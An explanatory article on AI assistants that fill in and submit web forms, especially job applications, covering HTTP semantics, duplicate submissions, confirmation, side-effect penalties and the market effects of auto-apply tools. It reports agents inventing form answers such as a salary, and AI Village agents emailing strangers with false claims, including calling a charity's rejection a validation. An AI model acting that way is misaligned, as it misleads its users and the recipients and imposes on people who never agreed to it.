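# AI assistants that submit job applications and other web forms: effects on others, reversibility, confirmation and disclosure

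## How an assistant submits a form on someone else's website

An AI assistant that operates web pages can do most of what a person does in a browser, including reading, clicking and typing. People use these assistants for tasks like booking tickets and updating records, many of which end in a form. Job applications have their own specialized tools, called *auto-apply services*, which find openings and send applications to them. A form differs from ordinary browsing because it ends in *submission*, the step that sends the text the assistant has typed into the page to the website's server. The server then holds a record of it on a computer that belongs to someone else.

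Several parties have a stake in that record. The user wants the job. The assistant's maker wrote the software and often runs it on its own machines. The *third-party site* is a website that neither of them runs, typically an employer's careers page. It is usually connected to an *applicant tracking system*, the software an employer uses to receive, store and sort applications. The *recipient* is the person or organisation that receives the submitted form, here a recruiter. The other applicants don't use the assistant, but their applications are in the same pool as the user's. The user and the maker have an arrangement with each other, but the other parties usually haven't agreed to anything about the assistant.

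Take Ruth, a bookkeeper, who gives her assistant her résumé and tells it to apply for an opening at a freight company. The company's form has:

- fields for her name, email address and telephone number
- a required question on whether she has a permit to work in the country
- a field for the salary she expects
- an optional section on ethnicity, sex and disability
- a box, already ticked, that adds her to a mailing list
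- a box certifying that everything in the form is true

Below these is the submit button. Ruth's résumé contains her contact details. It has nothing in it about a work permit or a salary.

### One application, step by step

The assistant first needs the page in a format that a language model can read. Some designs use a screenshot. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on six imitation websites, instead supplies a numbered list of links and a numbered list of forms as text, with each form's fields, current values, options and buttons. Real pages also contain obstacles such as cookie notices and advertisements. When Monjur and colleagues added one of each to their sites, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rates fell from near 80% to below 20%, though they ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting.

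The assistant then fills in the form. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes how its web agent does this. The model gets a list of the fields and picks the ones the task calls for. A separate prompt for each text field then has the model supply a value. The model is told to use the exact value if the task specifies one, and otherwise to "come up with a reasonable input value". Ruth's name and telephone number are in her résumé. The salary she wants isn't, so the model makes up a plausible figure and enters it without her knowledge.

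The software then goes back over any required fields that are still empty or that the page marks as invalid. This is sensible for a forgotten postcode but worse for the work-permit question, which the assistant could only answer accurately by leaving it blank. If the question is a drop-down menu, the model is instructed to choose the option that best fits the task.

The routine clicks tick-boxes without prompting the model for a value. If the software counts a required, unticked box as an empty field, this clean-up pass could tick the box certifying that everything is true without the model having considered the sentence beside it. The mailing-list box stays ticked and the demographic section stays blank unless the model chooses to change them. Finally, the model reviews the form and can change a field, press submit, or leave the form unsent.

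Whether an agent invents missing answers depends on how it is designed. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents that use computers, includes a run in which a simulated user authorises an agent to submit a feedback form but leaves out the answer to one required question. The agent fills in what it has, asks for the missing comment, enters the reply word for word, and submits the form without asking for permission again. On Ruth's form, an agent that behaved this way would ask two questions, about the permit and the salary, instead of making up answers. This is a single run selected for the paper, so it shows what the developers were aiming for but not how often the agent achieves it.

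Before the form is submitted, everything usually happens inside the browser, and closing the tab discards it. However, some sites save drafts as people type, and a form spread over several pages often sends each page when the user presses "next". Pressing submit makes the browser send the field names and values to the site's server, including a ticked mailing-list box that nobody noticed. Software on the server checks the data, writes a record to a database and returns a thank-you page. Soon afterwards Ruth receives an automatic email, and her application appears in the applicant tracking system, where a recruiter may open it that afternoon or not at all.

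### Requests that read and requests that change things

Under the web's rules, looking at the careers page and sending the form are different kinds of request. A browser sends requests to a server, which sends back responses, and each request includes a *method*, a word for the kind of request it is. GET fetches a page. POST gives the server data to process. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, is the current standard for these messages, and its first example of a use for POST is sending the fields of a form.

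Under the standard, a method is *safe* if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so a program using it neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe and POST is not. A safe request can still cause changes, since most servers log every request and following an advertisement may charge the advertiser. It counts as safe because the program did not ask for those changes and, according to Fielding, cannot be held accountable for them.

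The "safe" label is meant to let search-engine crawlers and similar programs follow links without risking harm. Fielding writes that software acting for a person should also distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents actions to the user, so that the user can know about an unsafe action before the request is sent. An older version of the standard, preserved in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, is broader. Under its wording, the software represents the user, who should be aware of actions with unexpected significance "to themselves or others". For a job application, those others include the recruiter and the other applicants.

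A second property matters once something goes wrong. A method is *idempotent* if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. An idempotent request can still do harm. DELETE, for example, removes something, and the thing is gone whether the request is sent once or five times, according to *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, an explainer from the software vendor ApyHub. All safe methods are idempotent, according to MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, but POST is not guaranteed to be.

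Neither property measures how much a change matters. A site can use POST for both a search box and a job application. An assistant can tell from the method that something may change on the server, but it has to work out from the page what that is.

### The same application twice

Suppose Ruth's assistant presses submit and half a minute later the browser reports a timeout. The request may never have arrived, or the server may have stored the application and its reply may have been lost on the way back. The assistant sees the same timeout either way. If it presses submit again and the first request did arrive, the freight company will have two applications from Ruth.

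In the standard, Fielding writes that a program should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it can tell that repeating is harmless or that the original never took effect. Fielding adds that some programs guess, and calls this approach riskier.

The usual engineering remedy, described by ApyHub, is an idempotency key, a unique code that the program attaches to the request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Ruth's assistant can't arrange this alone, since the freight company's server has to be set up to check for the code. But it can check whether the first attempt went through before trying again. Fielding's example is software for storing successive versions of files, which can check the state of the files after a failed connection and repair anything half-done before resending. For a job application, an assistant can look for the automatic email or for a list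 of past applications on the site.

Assistants make the old problem of duplicate submissions somewhat worse. The rule on retries covers programs that resend an identical message, but an assistant may well reload the page, fill in the form again and submit it, which the browser handles as a new request. The two applications may not match, because a model that made up a salary the first time can make up a different one the second time.

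The agent that Hwang and colleagues built consults a history of its actions at every step, but actions that end in an error are left out of that history. The errors they list include an invalid address and a page element that has gone stale. If a timeout on the submit button counted as the same kind of error, the agent would continue with no record of having pressed it.

### The Web Accelerator

GET requests are labelled safe because they should not change anything on a site, but that is true only if sites follow the rule. In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by using GET requests to fetch the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Within two days, users of Backpack, a new personal organiser from the software company 37signals, were losing pages.

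*Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, explained the cause. The company's applications used ordinary links for "delete" commands, and the accelerator followed them along with the other links. "Are you sure?" pop-ups did not prevent this, because they are scripts that run in the page when a person clicks, and the accelerator ignored them.

Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web, said that as a safeguard the program skipped links containing a question mark (Hicks, 2005, *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*). Google assumed that links that perform a function usually have one, but Mayer conceded that this might be wrong.

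People disagreed about who was at fault. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted to Hicks that deletions should be buttons, not links, but wanted Google to recognise that many sites depart from the standard. In the comments on Signal v. Noise, David Heinemeier Hansson argued that crawlers had never been able to reach pages behind a login, so developers had come to treat the rule as optional there. Other commenters replied that a site that deletes things in response to a GET request is broken.

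A Google employee also took that side on the blog ImperialViolet (2005) that October, and described an earlier case in which Google's crawler had deleted an entire website by following the "Delete this page" link at the bottom of each page. Fielding now requires the site's owner to disable an unsafe action when a request reaches it by a safe method. The sites were therefore at fault under the standard, but people had still lost their pages.

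Agents still have to make the kind of guesses Google made. Before attempting any task, the agent in *WebChallenger* explores a site by clicking through it, up to a limit of 75 elements per page and 500 pages per site. It skips buttons whose code marks them as submit buttons, and anything whose text matches words like "delete", "remove", "submit" or "save". This filter is much better than checking for a question mark, but it is still a guess based on appearances. The agent would skip a link labelled "Withdraw application" only if "withdraw" were on the list.

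### Where an agent can still stop

The designs of *WebChallenger* and *LOWAGENT* differ most in what happens just before a form is submitted. In Monjur and colleagues' benchmark, a single action, "fill", sets the fields that the model names and submits the form. They chose this so that an agent could get through a long form, such as a checkout page, in one step. Any field the model doesn't name keeps its existing value. If the model didn't name Ruth's mailing-list box, the box would stay ticked, and the completed form would never appear on the screen before it was sent. A developer could pause the action and show it to Ruth before it ran, but she would see only the values for the fields the model had named, not the ticked mailing-list box.

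*WebChallenger* does have a review step in which the agent can leave the form unsent. But the reviewer is the same model that filled in the form, and the published routine doesn't pause for the user. Hwang and colleagues recommend human oversight "for any consequential domain" but leave adding it to whoever deploys the agent. The agent's main loop also treats the whole routine, from choosing fields to the final click, as one action, so a safety check that looked only at the main loop's actions would have no more chance to step in than it would with "fill".

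In a benchmark, an agent can fill and submit a form in one step without harming anyone, because nobody receives the submission. Monjur and colleagues restore every website's database before each task, so a wrong submission only fails the task. *FormFactory* (2025) tests whether an agent given a form and a résumé can produce the clicks and keystrokes to complete the form. It uses 20 imitation forms, and the paper's stated reason is that testing on real platforms is often impractical. Test applications would also waste real employers' time. The three commercial models in *LOWAGENT* completed 84% to 86% of the English text tasks, and on live websites some of the failures would have left wrong records on somebody's server.

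### Who presses submit

Careery, which sells managed job applications, sorts competing products by who presses submit and how much of the user's time they still need. Most descriptions of these products come from companies that sell one, so they are better evidence of which features the products have than of how well those features work.

Autofill is at the cautious end of the range. JobWizard's *Job Application Autofill Extension* describes the usual arrangement: the user enters personal details once, opens an application form, clicks a button to fill it, checks the result and submits it personally. With a tool like this, Ruth can at least see the completed form, including the mailing-list box, before she submits it. Jobscan, another vendor, draws the main distinction between autofill, which assists the user, and auto-apply, which acts on the user's behalf.

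Some tools that submit applications still let the user see each one first. Jobscan's own product drafts applications and submits each one with the user's approval. According to Kickresume, JobCopilot users can either review each application before it goes out or let the service send applications by itself. JobCopilot scans the careers pages of more than 500,000 companies every couple of hours and answers screening questions, which on Ruth's form would include the one about the permit.

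CareerBoom (2026), which launched its Auto Apply Agent in July and reports more than 50,000 automated applications, also lets users choose between full automation and review. However, users review "opportunities" beforehand, and deciding to apply for a job is different from reading the answers that will be sent in the user's name. Users can look at applications after submission, and recruiters' replies go to a mailbox separate from the user's personal inbox. If the automatic emails go there too, Ruth could easily miss the only sign that an application had been sent twice.

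Some of these services run on the company's servers and apply on a schedule, so Ruth's browser need not even be open.

General personal assistants, such as OpenAI's Dots, are harder to classify because a job form is only one of many tasks a user might give them. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms among the tedious tasks the model can take over. The model can send the user a question and carry on with other work in the meantime. If no answer comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for the user on "consequential decisions". The model decides whether Ruth's expected salary is a consequential decision while it is filling in the form.

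## Which effects fall on other people, and how they add up

Submitting Ruth's application gives a recruiter one more application to read and the other applicants one more competitor. Such effects are part of applying for a job, and an assistant that avoided them would be useless. An *external side effect* is a consequence of the assistant's action that is outside the user's goal and affects someone or something other than the user.

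A consequence is part of the user's goal if she wants it or can't get what she wants without it. Ruth wants the recruiter to read her application, so the ten minutes it takes are an intended effect, even though the time is the recruiter's. If there is only one opening, she can't get the job without another applicant losing it, so that effect is part of her goal too. But if the assistant submits the form again after a timeout, the recruiter has to work out which copy to keep, and this is an external side effect because the second copy does nothing for Ruth.

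Mistakes that hurt only the user don't count as effects on other people. Suppose an assistant fills in Ruth's job application and invents a salary request $8,000 below what she would have asked for. If the company agrees to it, the error is serious, but only Ruth loses money.

An external side effect is similar to what economists call an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't included in the price. The two often coincide, but an externality can be deliberate, and a payment can eliminate it. If the freight company charged $5 per application to cover the reading, the cost of reading Ruth's duplicate would no longer be an externality. It would still be an external side effect, because it would take up the recruiter's time without achieving anything Ruth wants.

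### Two hard cases

Suppose Ruth accepts a job elsewhere on Monday and forgets to switch the assistant off. On Tuesday it sends the freight company an application with true answers, the right salary and a decent cover letter. The recruiter invites her to an interview and drops another candidate from the shortlist to make room, and Ruth declines. All of this is an external side effect, although the same application would have been intended if the assistant had sent it on Sunday. The only difference is that Ruth no longer wants the job, and checking the form won't reveal that.

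In mid-2025, the recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly reported in *What It Means to Apply for a Job Is Changing* that the average user of the auto-apply service Laboro applied to about 200 jobs, and that half of its users applied to every match the software suggested. Some candidates may first see the job description when a recruiter contacts them.

The definition has an odder result if Ruth applies because she wants interview practice. She wants the recruiter's time, so taking it counts as an intended effect, even if the recruiter doesn't welcome it. That seems tolerable, because Ruth is knowingly using someone and the fault lies with her rather than with how the assistant carried out the task.

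The other hard case is an account the assistant creates while applying. If the freight company accepts applications only from people with an account, opening one is a means to Ruth's goal. If the page lets applicants continue as guests, the account is unnecessary. Even a necessary account is no longer needed once the company has filled the job, but the company still has to store and protect it, which is an external side effect. Ruth may not know that the account exists or what password the assistant chose, but that risk falls on the user, not on other people.

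### "Side effect" in AI safety research

The term "side effect" came into AI safety through robots and simulated agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty on changing the environment. They reasoned that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good.

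Such a penalty needs a *baseline*, meaning a state of the world to compare with, and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated these as separate choices. At each step their agent receives

reward for the task − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d is the measure of deviation and β sets how heavily it counts. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase, because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs for an omelette, because there is no omelette otherwise. Ruth's guest button and compulsory account differ in the same way.

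The obvious baselines for measuring an agent's side effects can give it bad incentives. If the agent is penalized for differences from the world's starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. If the agent is penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, so that the two worlds match again. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step, and projected both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

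For the measure of deviation they proposed *relative reachability*:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is 1 if the agent is already at s, decreases with the time it would take to get there from x, and is 0 if the agent can't reach s from x. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty grows with the damage.

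Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked instead at the goals an agent could still achieve, which they called *attainable utility*. They gave the agent a set of extra reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to collect from state s if it began with action a. The penalty is the sum over all of them of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

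The extra goals can be random. In small grid worlds, as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, such as not pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck permanently. This is probably because many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that breaks expensive equipment makes nearly all the goals harder to achieve.

Neither measure does much to protect Ruth's recruiter. Submitting the form makes every state in which the company has never heard from Ruth unreachable, so relative reachability would penalise Sunday's application and Tuesday's equally. Attainable utility would barely penalise either, since sending a form takes away little of what the agent can do later. The recruiter's wasted morning would count only if one of the extra goals happened to depend on it. Turner and colleagues wanted designers to be able to correct an agent after giving it the wrong goal,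 so this isn't really a criticism of them.

Amodei and colleagues had noticed the gap. They called side effects a proxy for what they really cared about, harm to the interests of others, and pointed out that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took this up by putting other people's prospects into the reward itself. When their agent finishes in state s′, it receives

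α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a guess at how well others could do from that state, P(V) is the probability of that guess, and γ is a discount for the future. The α's are "caring coefficients". The agent is selfish if α₂ is zero and ignores its own reward if α₁ is zero. In one variant, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. That seems about right for a job form, since Ruth's assistant has no duty to make the recruiter better off.

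Somebody still has to choose the coefficients for the recruiter, the company and each rival applicant, because more precise measurements of the environment won't determine them. The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent runs, which gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But people still have to decide what goes into the score and which outcomes are undesirable.

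### Emails nobody asked for

The clearest case of agents imposing on strangers involves promotional emails rather than job applications. AI Village is a project of the non-profit Sage in which AI agents, each with a computer and an email account, pursue open-ended goals in public. In 2025 the agents were asked to reduce global poverty. One built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and several promoted it. Later they promoted a puzzle game. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, counted about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained false statements. One charity, Heifer International, turned the tool down in two emails, but the agents then told other charities that Heifer had "validated" it.

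Only a few dozen of the emails reached a person, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. A more competent agent would have used real addresses and bothered more people.

On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 had the goal of doing random acts of kindness and decided to thank Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's email address in the public record of a change he had made to Go's code and emailed him six paragraphs of appreciation, which made him furious. After sending the email, the agent confirmed that its sent-mail folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The log entries that Willison published include many such checks, but none of them is about whether Pike would want the email.

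The agent's goal was to be kind to Pike, but it angered him, an effect the goal didn't include. Willison objected that the organisers let agents write to strangers with no human review, and he thought that dwelling on the factual errors in the earlier emails missed the point. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that they had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email and should have done so sooner, though he expected that the emails had wasted very little time. Unlike Pike, who hadn't asked for the email, an employer who posts a vacancy has at least asked for applications.

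### A hundred applications each

Binksmith was probably right about how long one email takes, but small effects add up. The early research on side effects is of little help here. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 survey, noted that existing work had studied the actions of a single agent.

Suppose 1,000 job seekers are looking at 100 openings, each at a different employer, and each employer has time to read 100 applications. If every seeker applies to 10 openings, there are 10,000 applications, or 100 per opening, and employers read them all. If every seeker instead has an assistant that applies to all 100 openings, each employer receives 1,000 applications and still reads only 100, picked at random. Employers then read about 10 of each seeker's 100 applications, the same number as before, although the total sent has risen from 10,000 to 100,000.

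Each job seeker still has a good reason to send more applications, as the table shows for one person who sends a different number from everyone else.

| | Everyone sends 10 | One sends 100, the rest 10 | Everyone sends 100 | One sends 10, the rest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications in total | 10,000 | 10,090 | 100,000 | 99,910 |
| Share that employers read | 100% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| That one seeker's applications read | 10 | 99 | 10 | 1 |
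| Each other seeker's applications read | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |

If Ruth alone goes from 10 applications to 100, employers read 99 of them. If each employer then hires at random from the applications it has read, her chance of at least one offer rises from about 10% to about 63%. Employers read 89 fewer applications from the other 999 seekers, which is less than a tenth of an application each and too little for any of them to notice. Once everyone has switched to 100, Ruth can't go back to 10 alone, because employers would then read only one of her applications.

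The definition of an external side effect may not cover this. When an employer reads Ruth's application instead of a rival's, that is arguably just competition, which is part of her goal. But nobody's goal requires 90,000 unread applications on employers' servers. This waste is apparent only when the applications are counted together, and "externality" is the better word for Ruth's small contribution to it.

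One large market has moved roughly in this direction, though real employers don't read at random or stop at a fixed number. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short projects. Applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 63 in the period from then to July 2024. The number employers seriously considered per job rose from about 12 to about 17. An application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its earlier level, while the share of jobs that ended in a hire barely changed.

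### How many applications, and why

Most counts of applications come from companies that sell recruiting software, some of which also sell products for dealing with the high volume. ERE Weekly reported that in a 2025 survey by one such company, Greenhouse, 22% of US job seekers, and 31% of those in Generation Z, said they had used an AI agent to apply for a job. *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* (Hindustan Times, January 2026) cites Greenhouse data showing that the average candidate was sending 239% more applications than when ChatGPT was released. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform*, reported that Greenhouse was counting around 254 applicants per job by July 2026.

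Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (August 2026) reported about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. The figures come from Ashby's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026), whose chart shows 121 rather than 100 for the first quarter of 2021, and a peak of 319 at the end of 2024.

Andrew Losowsky, an editor at the news organisation The Markup, read the applications for an engineering job himself. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) reports that more than 400 arrived within 12 hours. Many applicants gave the same telephone number or email address as applicants with different names. Answers about why they wanted the job followed the same four-sentence pattern, and one person claimed to have built The Markup's own website. Losowsky took the advertisement off three large job boards in less than a day, and far fewer suspicious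 applications arrived after that. Honest applicants who relied on those boards lost their chance to apply. The case is an imperfect measure of the effects of assistants, because some of these applicants seem to have been impostors rather than real people whose tools applied too freely.

Assistants probably account for less of the overall rise in applications than the headline figures suggest. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, which draws on 165 million applications, reports hiring 30% below its 2021 level, recruiting teams 14% smaller, and 93% more applications per recruiter. If those figures cover the same companies, total applications rose by about 66% (1.93 × 0.86) and applications per hire by a factor of about 2.4 (1.66 ÷ 0.70). The drop in hiring alone would have raised applications per hire by 43%.

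The extra applications have several causes too. An executive at the job site Indeed blamed easy-apply buttons alongside chatbots when speaking to Axios. The timing also counts against assistants as the main cause. Ashby's ratio had already peaked by the end of 2024, and ERE Weekly was still calling AI agents relatively new in the middle of 2025. (Employers may have started closing postings early, which would hide later growth. A Swiss startup quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer stopped accepting applications after 600 in two days, and immediately rejected about half because it doesn't sponsor visas.)

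In Galdin and Silbert's sample from Freelancer.com, the number of workers rose 46% after ChatGPT's release and the number of jobs fell 17%, while applications per worker rose only 23%. Most of the increase in applications per job therefore came from more workers competing for fewer jobs.

Recruiters also seem to be coping better than the word "flood" implies. HR Dive reported in May 2026, citing Ashby's research, that hires per recruiter had recovered to about seven a quarter. Applications per hire in Europe, the Middle East and Africa have doubled since 2021, but Ashby (2026) found that recruiters were largely handling the extra applications. These figures don't show how many good applications went unread.

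### What a cover letter used to be worth

Besides adding to the volume of applications, one person's assistant can affect other applicants by making tailored cover letters less informative to employers. A letter written for one particular job used to take effort, and employers could treat that effort as a sign of a serious candidate. Economists call this a *signal*, and it works only while good candidates find it easier to send than poor ones do.

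Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on Freelancer.com by how closely each one engaged with the job advertised, and measured effort by the time workers spent on each proposal. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job successfully. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26 did, but by 2024 that figure had fallen to about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that scored higher had taken less time.

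They then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because workers had to compete on price. This is an extreme case, because employers can still learn something from real proposals.

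In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used the April 2023 launch of that AI tool as a natural experiment, since only workers on certain paid plans could use it. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs. They measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between the letter and the job advertisement. Using the tool raised this overlap by 1.3 standard deviations, and it rose most for workers whose earlier letters had been generic. Workers sent over three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the tool's button.

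After the tool launched, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% overall and by 36% among letters written without the tool. So workers who still tailored letters by hand got less for the effort because other people were using the tool. This effect on bystanders is among the most direct in this literature. The 36% may overstate it, since some of those letters could have been written with ChatGPT, whose use the platform didn't record.

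Employers instead relied more on a worker's reputation on the site, which became a 22% stronger predictor of a reply. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in how many jobs led to a hire. They suggest that the shift favours established workers over newcomers, and warn that the loss could be worse where employers have no reviews to consult, as at Ruth's freight company.

### Who started it

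Defenders of auto-apply tools fairly complain that employers automate too. According to Greenhouse figures in Axios, about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system, and only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the result an "AI doom loop", in which each side's tools give the other side a reason to use more. If software does the first sort, an unwanted application takes very little of a recruiter's time, but it can still push another applicant's down the list. Some employers, like The Markup, don't use AI to screen at all, and an assistant looking at a careers page usually can't tell whether the employer does.

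Greenhouse estimates that companies aren't actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of the jobs they post, which justifies some extra applications. If that were true of a fifth of the openings in the example, a seeker who wanted 10 real chances would need to send 12 or 13 applications, not 100.

A better defence is that forms are a greater burden for some people than for others. Retyping the same work history for every employer is tedious for most applicants, but for someone who has trouble using a keyboard, or who looks after children between two shifts, it may decide whether they apply at all. The gains for weaker writers in Cui and colleagues' study are consistent with this. This is a strong argument for assistants that fill in forms, but a much weaker one for sending ten times as many applications. People whom employers reject more often do, however, have reason to apply more widely.

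### Caps, fees and identity checks

Some employers limit how often a person can apply. OpenAI allows five applications in six months, according to Hindustan Times. That stops one person from applying for every role at OpenAI, but it wouldn't reduce the congestion in the example above, where each seeker applies only once to each of many employers. Only a limit on a person's total applications across employers would reduce it.

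Freelancer.com limits how many bids each member can make. When the AI tool launched, free members could make 6 bids a month, and members paying $8.95 a month could make 100. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why they saw no large increase in applications in the months after the launch. But a limit on each member doesn't limit the number of members, and Galdin and Silbert found twice as many applications per job on the same site over a longer period, largely because there were more workers.

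Greenhouse instead limits how often applicants can signal strong interest. Its "My Dream Job" feature lets a job seeker mark one application a month, across all the companies that use its software, as the one they care about most. Chait told Royle that employers hire these candidates at about five times the usual rate. Some of that gap must come from people choosing jobs that suit them, so it doesn't show that the label itself gets anyone hired. Still, the label gives employers roughly the signal that cover letters used to provide, and an assistant can't produce more of it by working faster, though employers still receive the other applications.

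Fees make each application cost something again, but the people who most need a job often have the least money. Employers can instead require more of each applicant's time. Greenhouse has bought an AI interviewing company so that every applicant can have an interview, and Chait argues that nobody will send thousands of applications if each one leads to an interview. AI interviews also put off genuine candidates, and 38% of applicants in Greenhouse's data have walked away from a job because it involved one. The interviews would stop deterring mass applications once an assistant could sit them for the applicant.

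Identity checks would have caught many of The Markup's applicants, and a cap on applications needs them, because otherwise one person can apply under several names. But they wouldn't stop 1,000 real people from sending 100 applications each. They also put applicants at risk, because people who are used to handing over identity documents would be easier to fool. Scammers copied The Markup's advertisement, set fake technical tests in its name, and then asked for financial details.

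The maker of an assistant could also limit how many applications each user sends. Unlike any single user, it can see how many its users send in total. But competition discourages such limits. Laboro used to sell applications in packages, and in mid-2025 it made the service free. If a maker held its users to 10 applications while its rivals offered 100, its users would be in the last column of the table, with employers reading one application out of ten.

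## What can and cannot be undone after a submission

Sending fewer applications means fewer mistakes, but some mistakes will still reach an employer. The harm from a mistake depends partly on how much Ruth or her assistant can correct.

Research on AI agents often sorts actions into three kinds. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if an exact inverse exists. An action is compensable if a further action can make the result acceptable, such as correcting a sent email or canceling a booked ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost is "prohibitive". The last condition makes irreversibility a matter of degree, because what counts as prohibitive depends on the size of the harm.

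*Residual loss* measures that degree directly. It is the harm left after the best available repair of a mistaken action, plus the cost of that repair:

residual loss = min over repairs r of (harm remaining after r + cost of r)

The residual loss, which is the harm left after a repair plus the effort of making it, is never larger than the original harm, because the error can always be left alone. Suppose an assistant fills in Ruth's job application and asks for a salary $8,000 below what she wanted. If she notices before the recruiter opens the application, a short email fixes it, and the residual loss is a few minutes for each of them. If the company has already made an offer at the lower figure, she might negotiate $5,000 of it back, which leaves a loss of $3,000 a year and some goodwill. If she has signed the contract, she may lose $8,000 a year until her next pay review.

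Waghmare and Sufi (2026) deliberately separate reversibility from severity in *Can You Undo It?*, whereas residual loss combines them. Separating them helps describe what software can restore, but residual loss is the better guide to how careful an assistant should be, because some irreversible mistakes are minor. For example, a typo in a cover letter that a recruiter has read is strictly irreversible but hardly worth interrupting Ruth for.

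### Four meanings of "undo"

People who ask whether they can undo a submission may mean any of four things:

- **Deleting the record.** The employer removes the application from its system.
- **Repairing the effect at a cost.** Ruth sends the right salary figure and the recruiter uses it.
- **Making the recipient not know.** This is possible only if nobody has read the application yet.
- **Cancelling the legal consequence.** A cancelled booking may release the customer from paying, for example.

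An employer can delete a job application an hour after a recruiter has read it, but the recruiter will still remember the salary the applicant asked for. Withdrawing the application also doesn't change the fact that someone ticked a box certifying that everything in it was true.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, it can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Ruth's assistant can keep a perfect copy of the blank form and still fail the last two conditions, because the application is on the employer's server. They place intentionally delivering content to an outsider in the most severe of five classes, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

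Applying such rules takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Some differences came from assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it.

### Compensating for a step

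Database researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that must all take effect or all fail. To guarantee this, the system usually locks the data until the transaction ends, so one that runs for hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, that take effect one at a time. Each step Tᵢ that might need undoing has a *compensating transaction* Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either

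T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if it has to give up after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction reverses the effect of one step without restoring the old data, which could erase later changes. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves an airline seat. Suppose this step raised the flight's reservations from 40 to 41, and two other customers then brought the total to 43. Resetting the count to 40 would erase their bookings, so the compensating transaction subtracts one, which leaves 42. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem with files, where restoring a saved copy erased work that someone else had since added.

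Garcia-Molina and Salem thought it was possible to compensate for some actions outside the database too. A second letter can explain that the first was a mistake, and a message to the bank can stop a cheque. But they conceded that there may be no way to undo firing a missile.

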